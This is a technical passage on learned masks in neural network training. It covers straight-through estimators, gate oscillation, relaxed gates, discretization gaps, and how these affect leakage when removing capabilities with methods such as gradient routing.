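| Forward pass | Uses 0 or 1 in place of s | Unchanged |
| Backward pass | Proceeds as if s had not been rounded | Multiplies gradients by the mask |
| Source of the mask | Training | A rule that the developer wrote |
| Reason for altering the gradient | The true gradient is 0 | The developer wants to block the true gradient |

The theory of straight-through estimators (STEs) applies directly to learned masks but only by analogy to fixed ones. Training with a fixed mask, like training with an STE, updates parameters with something other than the true gradient, so the loss may not fall.

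For masks on parameter gradients, as in SGTM, the answer is simple. If parameter k has gradient g_k and mask α_k, a small step of plain gradient descent changes the loss on those examples by about

$$-\eta \sum_k \alpha_k\, g_k^2$$

The first-order change in loss is never positive when every mask weight α is 0 or more, so neither hard nor soft parameter masks can increase the loss on the current batch if the step is small enough. Masks on activation gradients do not guarantee this, because they also alter the gradients of removable neurons. If a neuron's direct gradient is 0.3 and the blocked path would have added −0.4, the full gradient is −0.1, so the masked update moves the neuron in the wrong direction.

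### A gate that never settles

Let the gate m have the loss (m − 0.2)²/2. A soft gate would settle at 0.2, but a hard gate can only be 0 or 1. The gradient with respect to m is m − 0.2, which is 0.8 when the gate is open and −0.2 when it is closed. The STE passes this gradient to s, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the gate cycles as follows.

| Step | s | Gate | Gradient | Change in s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
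| 1 | 0.500 | Open | 0.8 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 0.492 | Closed | −0.2 | +0.002 |
| 3 | 0.494 | Closed | −0.2 | +0.002 |
| 4 | 0.496 | Closed | −0.2 | +0.002 |
| 5 | 0.498 | Closed | −0.2 | +0.002 |
| 6 | 0.500 | Open | 0.8 | −0.008 |

The gate is open on one step in five, so its average over time is 0.2, the value a soft gate would have at every step. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, analysed the same kind of one-weight problem and found that the frequency of the oscillation depends only on how far the ideal value is from the nearest allowed one. A learning rate ten times smaller makes the swings in s ten times smaller, but the gate is still open on one step in five.

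The oscillation comes from the rounding. Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, split the STE gradient for a one-weight linear model into the ordinary gradient and a rounding term. For this gate,

$$m - 0.2 = (s - 0.2) + (m - s)$$

Near the threshold, the ordinary gradient is 0.3 and pushes s down towards 0.2. The rounding term is stronger than the ordinary gradient. It is 0.5 when the gate is open and −0.5 when it is closed, so it always pushes s back to the threshold.

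The oscillating gate does poorly even on its own loss. The loss is 0.32 when the gate is open and 0.02 when it is closed, and the oscillating gate averages 0.08, four times the loss of a gate that stays closed.

A hard gate that oscillates between open and closed also lets through some of the gradient from forget data. When the gate controls whether a shared neuron takes part in processing that data, the neuron's weights receive the full gradient while the gate is open and none while it is closed. If the gate is open for 200 of 1,000 such steps, then under plain gradient descent it lets through about as much gradient as a constant soft gate of 0.2. The neuron can therefore still learn the capability, even though the multiplier is always exactly 0 or 1. GRAM's random updates to its core have the same effect, but the developer chooses the fraction. Under Adam, the oscillating gate can let through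 quite a different amount from the constant soft gate, and so can GRAM's random updates.

### Why the substitute gradient can stop in the wrong place

The STE's bias is easiest to see when the network opens each gate at random with a trained probability p. The average loss of the gate in the example is then 0.32p + 0.02(1 − p). This falls by 0.30 as p goes from 1 to 0, so the true gradient always pushes p towards 0. The average STE gradient is instead proportional to

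$$0.8p - 0.2(1-p) = p - 0.2$$

The average gradient from the straight-through estimator (STE) is zero at p = 0.2 and pushes p upwards when p is lower. Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025) explain the general problem in *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*. Training needs the difference in loss between an open and a closed gate, but the STE uses the slope of the loss at whichever state occurred. The two are equal only if the loss is a straight line between the states.

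Averaging the slopes at both ends gives (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, which is exactly right for a quadratic loss. A single run gives the slope at only one end, so an estimator that averages them has to scale each slope by 0.5 divided by the probability of the state that occurred. For a gate that opens 1% of the time, the factor is 50 when it opens, which makes the gradient very noisy. Walker and colleagues argue that the ordinary STE is a reasonable compromise between bias and noise. They also explain that depth makes the bias worse because every layer adds another straight-line approximation. They prove that the bias disappears under conditions that real networks don't satisfy, which include firing probabilities linear in the previous layer's outputs and a loss linear in the final outputs.

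Nagel and colleagues question whether "bias" means anything for a deterministic gate, because the network never uses the latent weight to make predictions. But in this example, the random and deterministic gates both end up open a fifth of the time, although staying closed would give a lower loss.

### When the loss falls and when it doesn't

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, proved that some versions of the STE do lower the loss. They studied a network with two trainable layers, in which each hidden neuron outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. They compared three substitutes for the derivative of that step:

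- The identity rule always uses 1.
- The ReLU rule uses 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.
- The clipped ReLU rule uses 1 only for inputs between 0 and 1.

With the ReLU or clipped ReLU rule, the loss falls at every step and training converges to a minimum or a saddle point (a flat point that is not a minimum). The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, unlimited data, a small enough learning rate, first-layer weights that stay away from zero, and labels from a network of the same form. With the identity rule, the substitute gradient isn't zero at some local minima, so training can approach one of them and then move away, raising the loss.

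Yin and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A 20-layer network with 4-bit activations reached 91.2% accuracy with the clipped rule, 86.6% with the ReLU rule and 54.2% with the identity rule. When they took the good solutions that the clipped and ReLU rules had found and continued training with the identity rule at a learning rate of 0.00001, loss and error rose significantly within 20 epochs. A very low learning rate at the end of training therefore can't substitute for freezing when the network computes a gate from its input, because a poor estimator can slowly undo a good mask.

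Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable result for the identity rule on a different problem. Ying fixes the output weights at c or −c for a single constant c, starts the first layer at zero, and uses the hinge loss, which ignores examples that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. If the network is wide enough, its whole first layer moves along a single vector u. The STE then behaves exactly like gradient descent on an ordinary convex loss for u, which is the perceptron rule from the 1950s. Yin and colleagues trained both layers on squared error, so the two results don't conflict.

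Ying's stability bounds concern how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced, not whether its gates stop switching. After n² steps on n examples, the average of u over training has an expected convex loss at most a constant times 1/√n above that of any fixed alternative. This result requires inputs of bounded length, but they need not be normally distributed. It doesn't by itself bound the classification error rate.

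A further result bears on whether the network settles. If every input has length at most R and a unit vector separates the two classes with margin γ, a single pass through the data changes the weights at most R²/γ² times. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is at most 100 changes, however long the pass. After 10,000 examples, a network picked at random from the run has an expected error of at most 1%, and a majority vote over all the networks in the run has an expected error of at most 2%. Neither bound applies to the last network. Ying also constructs two datasets that differ in a single example but produce final classifiers that disagree about a test point.

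### Finding the right mask and leaving it again

Jeong and colleagues studied a network in which both the weights and the activations are binary, so training needs a straight-through estimator (STE) for each. A hidden network with n binary weights generates the labels, and training has to recover those weights from N examples. They assume normally distributed inputs and a known, fixed second layer.

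They prove that a number of examples proportional to n² is enough for the average of the binary weights over training to come so close to the correct weights that rounding it recovers them exactly. For the weights at individual steps, they prove only that training reaches the correct values repeatedly, and the proof requires a number of examples proportional to n⁴. In their experiments, both requirements appeared to grow roughly as n², though the weights at the final step still needed more examples than the average did.

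If the labels contain random noise, training also repeatedly moves away from the correct binary weights, with a probability of at least about one half over the random draw of the data. The noise produces a nonzero straight-through gradient even at the correct weights, so the latent weights keep drifting in the same direction until one crosses zero and its binary weight flips. This happened in a demonstration with 25 weights and 140 noisy examples.

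The proof follows one latent weight at a time. When the binary weight is wrong, the data pushes it strongly towards the right value. When it is right, only a small disturbance remains. Let ρ be the largest possible disturbance divided by the strong push. If ρ is below 1/5, every spell at the wrong value lasts a single step, and the next one can't begin until at least (1 − 2ρ)/ρ steps have passed. In the long run the weight is therefore wrong at most a fraction

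$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

of the time. The gate that opened a fifth of the time has ρ = 0.2, just outside the condition, and follows the same pattern of one wrong step and several right ones.

For ρ = 0.1, the limit is one step in nine. That is harmless for a single weight, but a mask has many. If 100 gates were each independently wrong a ninth of the time, all would be right on fewer than one step in 100,000. A developer who stopped training and kept the current mask would therefore almost always keep some wrong gates, whereas rounding each gate's average would get all 100 right.

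These guarantees depend on the data. When Jeong and colleagues used inputs with a nonzero mean, the method often failed, and more examples didn't help. Normalizing the inputs (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) largely fixed the problem. On handwritten digits, a binarized network reached about 30% training accuracy without normalization and 96% with it.

*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) analyses training in the high-dimensional limit and finds that the error on new data plateaus and then drops sharply. The length of the plateau depends on the range of values that the quantizer allows. If learned masks behave the same way, a developer who freezes a mask as soon as the error levels off could be freezing it before the drop.

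### Oscillation in real networks

Nagel and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs with 3-bit weights (eight possible values) and found that about 5% of the weights were still oscillating between neighbouring values at the end of training. Many latent weights lay at a threshold, as in the gate example.

Part of the damage came through batch normalization, whose running averages mixed activations from before and after each switch. Recomputing the averages after training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%. Recomputing them hardly changed the accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network in which each output sums over many more weights, so the effects of individual switches averaged out.

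The researchers then took the trained network and randomly resampled every oscillating weight, with the probability of each value proportional to the time the weight had spent there. The average training loss was 1.355, compared with 1.357 for the values at the last training step, so those values were no better than a random draw. Choosing the values by optimization instead lowered the loss to 1.307 and raised accuracy from 69.5% to 70.1%.

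The paper tests two ways to stop the oscillation during training. Dampening adds a penalty that pulls each latent weight towards the nearest allowed value, away from the threshold. Freezing tracks how often each weight switches and fixes any weight that exceeds a chosen frequency at the value it has taken most often, for the rest of training. The table gives accuracy after recomputing the batch-normalization averages.

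| Treatment | Accuracy (%) | Weights still oscillating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.50 | 4.93 |
| Dampening at constant strength 0.001 | 69.96 | 0.21 |
| Dampening at constant strength 0.01 | 68.57 | 0.01 |
| Dampening, strength rising from 0 to 0.001 | 70.37 | 1.63 |
| Freezing above a frequency of 0.015 | 70.13 | 1.23 |
| Freezing above a frequency of 0.01 | 69.18 | 0.06 |
| Freezing, threshold falling from 0.04 to 0.01 | 70.33 | 0.04 |

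Strong dampening or freezing from the start almost eliminated oscillation, but it left the network less accurate than one trained without either method, because it fixed many weights before training had found good values for them. Increasing the strength over time worked best. Dampening added about a third to the training time, while freezing added almost nothing.

The gate example shows why the strength of dampening matters. If the penalty λ(s − m)² is added to the gate's loss, the gradient on s near the threshold becomes 0.8 − λ when the gate is open and λ − 0.2 when it is closed. When λ is below 0.2, the gate keeps oscillating. When λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, an open gate still moves towards closing and a closed gate stays closed, so the gate settles in the closed state, which is the better one. When λ is above 0.8, the gate stays in whichever state it was in when the developer switched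 the penalty on.

Researchers disagree about which weights to freeze. Nagel and colleagues freeze those that switch most often. Wenshøj and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Liu and colleagues to freeze those that switch least often, arguing that frequent switching means no allowed value is clearly better, while rare switching means the ideal value lies close to an allowed one. In the gate example, a target of 0.02 makes the gate open 2% of the time, and closing it permanently does almost no harm. With a target of 0.45, neither state fits well and freezing the gate does more harm. But that gate also passes the most forget gradient, so a developer who wants to prevent leakage has the strongest reason to close it.

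Wenshøj and colleagues go further and argue that training with quantization works because of oscillation. They trained networks with unquantized weights and a penalty that pushes weights towards the quantization thresholds, and matched the accuracy of quantized training at 3 bits and above on CIFAR-10. Their networks also kept more of their accuracy when quantized afterwards to a different number of bits. If masks behave similarly, oscillating gates may train the rest of a network to work whether each gate is open or closed. GRAM gets that benefit for general text by switching its modules on at random, without having a learned gate control when forget data reaches the core.

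### A different substitute rarely helps

Many researchers have tried to improve the STE with a substitute derivative that follows the step more closely. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, list 15 such proposals and prove that, for quantized weights, a large class of them trains almost exactly like the plain STE. The proof requires a small learning rate and a substitute derivative that is always positive and changes smoothly. The developer also has to adjust the learning rate and the starting weights under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam.

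This is because a positive multiplier changes how fast a latent weight moves but not its direction, so the weight still crosses the same thresholds. A soft gradient weight has a similar effect when nothing opposes it. Adam then removes most of the difference in speed, because at a small learning rate the multiplier hardly changes from one step to the next. This is also why Nagel and colleagues found that estimators that only rescale the gradient can't stop oscillation. Dampening can, because it adds a term that may reverse the gradient's direction.

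Schoenbauer and colleagues trained networks with 2-bit weights using the plain STE and a more elaborate estimator. For comparison, they also tested the effect of changing the learning rate by 1%. In a small network for handwritten digits, 98.3% of the quantized weights matched under the two estimators, compared with 98.7% after the learning rate change. In ResNet50, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the figures were 68.9% and 75.6%. Skipping the adjustment lowered the agreement in ResNet50 only to 67.5%, so that experiment is weak evidence for the theorem, although accuracy differed by only about one percentage point.

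In the ResNet50 experiment, changing the learning rate by 1% gave about a quarter of the weights a different final value, with little apparent effect on accuracy. Many masks may therefore fit the training data about equally well, and the loss does little to favor one that, like gradient routing, confines a capability to a known place.

The theorem doesn't cover quantized activations, where Yin and colleagues found that the choice of substitute could change accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. A developer who learns a stored mask can probably use the plain STE, but one who learns gates that depend on the input should choose the substitute carefully.

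### When to freeze a learned mask

The experiments suggest that freezing gates late in training gives better accuracy. The developer would let the gates move at first, keep a running average of each gate's state, and freeze more of them as training goes on, each at its average rounded to 0 or 1. In the example the average is 0.2, so the gate would be frozen closed, whereas freezing it in its state at a randomly chosen step would leave it open one time in five. The remaining parameters can then adapt to the fixed mask.

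A gate needs to be frozen early to prevent leakage, because closing it doesn't undo what other parameters learned while it was open. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter learns 99% of the capability in 44 full-strength steps. A gate that opens on every fifth step allows that many within about 220 training steps, long before most developers would freeze it. If the gate is part of a stored mask and closing it deletes a neuron, what that neuron learned is deleted too, but other neurons that trained alongside it keep what they learned. If the gate only switches off a shared neuron for forget data, the neuron keeps everything it learned, which still affects its output on other inputs.

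None of these quantization experiments measured leakage, so the size of the problem in a real learned mask is unknown. A developer who has labels can avoid it by fixing the gates from the first step, as SGTM does with its gradient masks. Without labels, the mask has to be learned. The developer could learn it in a trial run, round the averages, and then train a new model from scratch with that mask fixed, so that no gate switches while the new model's shared parameters are training.

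## What is lost when a relaxed mask is rounded to zeros and ones?

A developer can also learn a mask without the straight-through estimator (STE) by using a relaxation, in which each gate takes a value between 0 and 1 during training. The loss then has an ordinary gradient with respect to each gate, and the developer rounds every gate to 0 or 1 at the end. The weakness of this method is that training optimizes the soft network, but the developer uses the rounded one. The difference in behaviour between the two is called the discretization gap, and most studies report it as lost accuracy.

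### Gates with a temperature

The simplest relaxed gate is a sigmoid with a temperature τ:

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta/\tau}}$$

Training adjusts θ, and τ sets how sharply the gate switches around θ = 0. With θ = −1, the gate is at 0.27 when τ is 1, 0.018 when τ is 0.25 and 0.00005 when τ is 0.1, but it never reaches exactly 0. Developers usually lower τ during training, which they call annealing, so that the gates start soft and end almost hard. In this example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 also shrinks the gate's derivative, m(1 − m)/τ, by a factor of about 430, so under plain gradient descent a gate on the wrong side of θ = 0 tends to stay there.

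The Concrete distribution adds noise so that the gate tries both states. For each forward pass, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

Here α is trainable and β is the temperature. The gate is above 0.5 with probability α/(1 + α) at any temperature, and a lower β moves its values closer to 0 and 1. The Gumbel-softmax extends this to a choice among several options. Option i has a trainable score zᵢ and a noise term gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and its weight is

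$$\frac{e^{(z_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + g_j)/\tau}}$$

Walker and colleagues explain that the gradient estimate from such a relaxation becomes unbiased as the temperature approaches 0, but its variance rises sharply. A common compromise is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the soft weights in the backward pass. It is biased at every temperature but usually balances bias and variance better.

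Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted gates that reach exactly 0 during training. Their hard concrete gate stretches s from the range 0 to 1 to a wider one, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and clips the result:

$$z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1))$$

With log α = 0 and β = 0.5, the gate is exactly 0 on 23% of draws, exactly 1 on another 23%, and in between on the rest. To close gates, Louizos and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the probability that each gate is not 0. That probability is a smooth function of α, so gradient descent can lower it:

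$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta \log\frac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

The final gate, used after training, omits the noise and equals min(1, max(0, 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)). It can still be a fraction, such as 0.043 when log α = −2. At log α = −2.4 it is exactly 0, but during training at that setting the noise opened the gate at least slightly on about 23% of forward passes. A zero in the finished mask therefore doesn't show that no forget gradient passed through that gate.

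### From soft to hard during training

Other methods give each gate or weight a pull towards the allowed values and strengthen it over time. Bai, Wang and Liberty (2018), in *ProxQuant*, train networks whose weights must end at −1 or +1. For a gate that must end at 0 or 1, their penalty would be the distance to the nearer value:

$$R(m) = \min(|m|,\, |m - 1|)$$

After each gradient step, a proximal step moves the gate by a fixed amount towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, without overshooting. If that amount is 0.02 and the gradient steps don't move the gate, a gate at 0.05 reaches 0 in three steps. Bai and colleagues increase the penalty's strength in proportion to the number of steps, so training is almost unconstrained at first.

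The penalty's corner at 0 produces exact zeros. Suppose forget data pulls a gate open with a steady gradient of 0.05. A smooth penalty of m²/2 has no slope at 0, so the gate settles at 0.05, where the penalty's slope equals the pull. A penalty of |m| has a slope of 1 just above 0, which is stronger than the pull, so the gate stays at exactly 0. *PARQ* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition for a penalty made of straight segments with a corner at each allowed value. A weight can rest at a corner for a range of loss gradients, but it can rest between corners only if its loss gradient exactly balances the slope of that segment.

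In practice, PARQ works through a function that turns a latent weight into the weight used in the forward pass. A version for a gate with latent value s would be

$$m = \min(1, \max(0,\; 0.5 + \rho\,(s - 0.5)))$$

At a slope ρ of 1, the gate m equals s. As ρ grows, the function steepens around 0.5 and more gates reach exactly 0 or 1, until at an infinite slope it is a hard step. PARQ computes the gradient at m and applies it unchanged to s, as the straight-through estimator (STE) does, so the method becomes the STE by the end of training, when the function is a hard step.

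*BinaryRelax* (2018) instead mixes the latent value with its rounded value and imposes full rounding only late in training. For a gate with latent value s, the mixture would be (s + λ·round(s))/(1 + λ), with λ rising over time. The table compares the two rules.

| Latent value s | PARQ, ρ = 1 | PARQ, ρ = 2 | PARQ, ρ = 10 | BinaryRelax, λ = 1 | BinaryRelax, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
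| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

PARQ closes the gates nearest to 0 first, and closes them completely, while BinaryRelax keeps every gate with a latent value above 0 at least partly open until the final phase.

Soft gates also provide gradient information that the STE lacks. Bai and colleagues illustrate this with two loss functions, which for a gate m become |m − 0.25| and |m − 0.75|. Both have a slope of −1 at m = 0 and +1 at m = 1. The STE uses only the slopes at those two points, so it treats the functions identically, even though the first is lower with the gate closed (m = 0) and the second with it open (m = 1). At m = 0.5 the slopes have opposite signs, so a soft gate there moves in the right direction in both cases.

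Theory provides only limited assurance that such a method will converge. Bai and colleagues construct a one-weight problem in which methods like BinaryRelax, which accumulate gradients in a latent weight, oscillate forever at a fixed penalty strength. Jin and colleagues prove that both the weights at the last step and their average over training converge. Last-step convergence would let a developer keep the final mask, but the proof requires the loss and penalty to be convex, and neural network losses are not.

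### A hundred gates at 0.05

A gate at 0.05 looks almost closed, but many such gates can add up. Suppose that 100 gates each pass on a signal of size 1, that the next layer adds them up, and that the loss is lowest when the total is 5:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{100} - 5)^2$$

With all 100 gates at 0.05, the total is 5 and the loss is 0, so training leaves the gates unchanged. Rounding sets every gate to 0, which lowers the total to 0 and raises the loss to 12.5. A hard mask with any five gates open would have a loss of 0, but rounding each gate separately doesn't produce one.

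Pushing gates closer to 0 or 1 doesn't solve the problem. With 1,000 gates at 0.005, rounding still raises the loss to 12.5. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, uses this construction to prove that a relaxed network can be optimal, with every gate arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and still perform worse by a fixed amount when rounded.

Testing the gates one at a time would also underestimate the damage. Closing a single gate raises the loss by 0.00125, so a developer who added up 100 such tests would expect a total rise of 0.125, a hundredth of the actual rise. The sum is too low because the loss grows with the square of the missing signal.

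The example assumes that all the signals have the same sign. If their signs were random, the signals through 100 gates at 0.05 would typically add up to about 0.5. But training tends to give them the same sign, because each gated neuron receives the same error signal from the next layer.

Annealing can help while training continues, because cooling magnifies small differences in θ and so can open a few gates fully and close the others. The STE also finds a good mask here if the latent values differ slightly and the steps are small. All gates start closed, every latent value rises, and gates open one by one until the fifth brings the gradient to 0.

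*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) describes the soft gates as hedging. A relaxed network can lower its loss by blending options that don't work well individually, whereas a network trained with hard choices has to find options that work well on their own.

### How large are the gaps in practice?

Some of the largest gaps come from differentiable architecture search. This method trains a large network in which every connection contains several candidate operations, such as convolution and pooling, each with a soft weight. After training, the program keeps only the operations and connections with the largest weights. In *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained such a network to 87.87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. Rounding the soft weights, with everything else unchanged, reduced accuracy to 10.34%, about the level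 of guessing.

The later layers had learned to process a blend, and rounding replaced it with an input they had never seen. The choice of operation can also be nearly arbitrary. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) cites a connection whose three largest weights were 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170.

Tian and colleagues then added an entropy penalty, which is smallest when one option has all the weight. They tested it while keeping different numbers of the 14 connections, and trained each resulting architecture from scratch.

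| Connections kept | Accuracy before and after rounding, no penalty (%) | Accuracy before and after rounding, with penalty (%) | Error after retraining, no penalty (%) | Error after retraining, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.87 → 10.03 | 85.52 → 64.23 | 5.83 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 87.87 → 9.87 | 85.63 → 85.42 | 4.79 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 87.87 → 10.12 | 84.76 → 71.85 | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 87.87 → 9.96 | 84.29 → 64.24 | 2.91 | 2.64 |

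Even the architectures that collapsed to 10% accuracy exceeded 94% after retraining, so most of the collapse came from parameters that had adapted to the soft weights, and less from keeping the wrong connections. The choice of connections still mattered, especially when few remained. With three connections left, the penalty cut the final error by more than a third. *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* (2024) also reports that an entropy penalty helps. A network trained without one collapsed after losing 20% of its connections, while a heavily penalized network lost 30% with no noticeable drop in performance.

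Rounding usually reduces accuracy less in logic gate networks. Each neuron in them takes two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or OR, to apply. During training it outputs a weighted mixture of all 16, and afterwards it keeps only the function with the largest weight. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found that rounding lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3%, and that the drop was larger in deeper networks. In a 12-layer network, almost half of the neurons were about as far from settling on one function after training as before it.

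To reduce the gap, they used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which shrank it by 98% and left no neurons undecided. But a relaxed network can also close the gap without this method if its gates become confident enough. In *LILogic Net*, Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025) measured a final difference of less than 0.1 percentage points.

Rounding keeps only the function with the largest weight, which isn't always the one closest to what the neuron computes. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron with weight 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. This is closest to "A or B", but rounding picks "output A", which returns 0 for (0,1).

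Researchers disagree about why the straight-through Gumbel-softmax works. Yousefi and colleagues argue that the noise steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where rounding does less damage. Kim tested noise and hard choices separately on a simple version of the handwritten-digit task. The table shows the largest accuracy gap for each combination at a temperature of 2.

| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
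|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | 24% | 40% |
| Hard choice | 0% | 1% |

In this experiment, the hard forward pass closed the gap, and noise made the soft mixture worse. Yousefi and colleagues found that noise helped even without hard choices. The two studies used different datasets and settings, which may explain the difference. In both, the gap was smallest when the forward pass made hard choices.

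### When relaxed training gives a better network

A network trained with hard choices and no noise has nothing left to round, so its gap is zero. It can still be worse than a network that starts soft, so a fair comparison uses the accuracy of the final rounded networks. Jin and colleagues compared the STE, BinaryRelax and PARQ on image classifiers with 1-bit weights, including ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and DeiT, a family of transformers. They averaged three runs for each figure.

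| Network and dataset | Full precision (%) | STE (%) | BinaryRelax (%) | PARQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.82 | 89.56 | 89.98 | 90.48 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.08 | 91.55 | 91.75 | 91.34 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.60 | 66.17 | 66.14 | 66.71 |
| DeiT-Ti, ImageNet | 71.91 | 51.62 | 52.62 | 52.51 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet | 79.80 | 70.07 | 70.69 | 71.06 |

Relaxed training usually does better, but by at most about one percentage point. With 4-bit weights, the three methods are within 0.3 points of each other on these networks. With PARQ, the damage from rounding occurs during training, while the network can still adapt. In the training curve for a 2-bit DeiT-Ti, PARQ's loss follows that of the full-precision network at first, rises as the slope steepens, and ends close to that of the STE.

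Bai and colleagues found a similar advantage of about 0.2 percentage points over the STE on 1-bit ResNets. On a small language model with 1-bit weights, their method reduced perplexity from 372 to 289. But when both methods used a quantizer that fitted a scale to each row of weights, the STE did slightly better, with a perplexity of 104.7 against 106.2. The choice of allowed values mattered much more than the choice between soft and hard training.

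Hard choices can also commit a network too early. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a router had to learn which basic logical operations to combine. Soft routing with a falling temperature reached 100% accuracy within 100 steps, while the straight-through Gumbel-softmax settled on a poor assignment and stalled at 88.5%. Kim found that the same estimator fell from about 98% to 50% accuracy at low temperatures, while the STE without noise remained stable. In experiments by Yousefi and colleagues, the Gumbel version's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.8% at a temperature of 1, compared with 54.7% at 0.01 and 49.0% at 2.

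Gerlach trained logic gate networks softly for part of the run, rounded every gate at once, and then continued training. The table compares this compromise with rounding at the end and with Kim's method, which makes hard choices throughout and adjusts the temperature of the backward pass.

| Network | Rounded at the end (%) | Rounded partway, then trained on (%) | Hard choices throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
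| Compact-S | 64.6 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Compact-M | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.2 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 59.3 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

Gerlach rounded the gates in the two Compact networks after 400,000 training steps. More complex schedules that froze neurons or layers at different times did not consistently work better.

Gerlach also looked for a way to predict which gates are safe to round. A gate's entropy predicted the measured change in loss poorly, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.45 depending on the layer. Multiplying the loss gradient at the gate's output by the change rounding would cause in that output gave correlations of 0.58 to 0.99. But this score applies to one gate at a time. In the example with 100 gates, the gradient is 0 at the optimum, so every gate would score 0 and look safe to round.

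### What rounding leaves in the kept parameters

In all these experiments, the network loses accuracy on a task the developer wants it to perform. Rounding changes only the gates, so the other parameters keep what they learned while the gates were partly open. A developer who is removing a capability can therefore mistake a large discretization gap on forget data for success, because performance on that data is supposed to fall.

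A small model shows how misleading the result can be. Let a removable parameter u and 100 shared parameters w₁ to w₁₀₀ produce the output

$$y = u + 0.05\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_{100})$$

The forget loss is (y − 1)²/2, so y = 1 means the model has the full capability. All parameters start at 0, and training uses plain gradient descent. Because of the gates, each shared parameter moves 0.05 units for every unit that u moves. Training ends with u at 0.8 and every shared parameter at 0.04. The table shows y if the developer then deletes u, compared with training in which the gates were closed from the start.

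| Gates during training | u deleted, gates unchanged | u deleted, gates rounded to 0 | u deleted, gates set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After rounding, both models have the same forget loss, but in the first model the shared parameters still hold the capability. Setting 25 of its 100 gates to 1 would bring y back to 1. With the gates at 0.05, the model's output reflected only a twentieth of what the shared parameters had learned. The gates also slowed learning, but the forget data still reinforced the same content in all 100 parameters.

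As with a learned hard gate, deleting the gated neurons removes what they stored but not what other parameters learned. Here, a gate at 0.05 let a twentieth of the usual gradient pass through each neuron to earlier layers. If the gated neurons stay in the model, an unusual wording that fails to close the gates, or an attacker with access to the model file, could bring the capability back.

Rounding can also increase leakage directly. A gate at 0.6 rounds to 1, so forget data passes through it at full strength instead of 60%. A developer who cares more about removal than general performance could raise the threshold, closing every gate below a value such as 0.9, and accept a larger loss on retain data.

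Annealing has the same timing problem as freezing a learned hard mask late, because the gates are soft early in training, when the network learns fastest. Gerlach's Compact networks trained for 400,000 steps before rounding. GRAM does the opposite: it switches modules fully on or off during training and allows continuous adjustment only afterwards.

None of the experiments on discretization gaps measured leakage, but a developer could check for it. A sharp rise in forget loss at rounding means the capability had been passing through the relaxed gates. The developer could then run a relearning test, comparing the model with a second one trained from scratch with the rounded mask fixed. If the first model relearns faster, the soft phase probably left traces of the capability.

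Tian and colleagues' results suggest that the second model may also be the better one to use, because a mask from a relaxed run can be good even when the parameters trained with it stop working once the mask is rounded.

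## Do hard masks protect old knowledge better than soft penalties?

Research on continual learning, unlike the studies of rounding, tests whether a mask protects particular parameters from particular data. Researchers train one network on a series of tasks, without access to data from earlier tasks. Ordinary training then overwrites what the network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, some methods penalize changes to important weights, and others block them completely.

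### Springs on important weights

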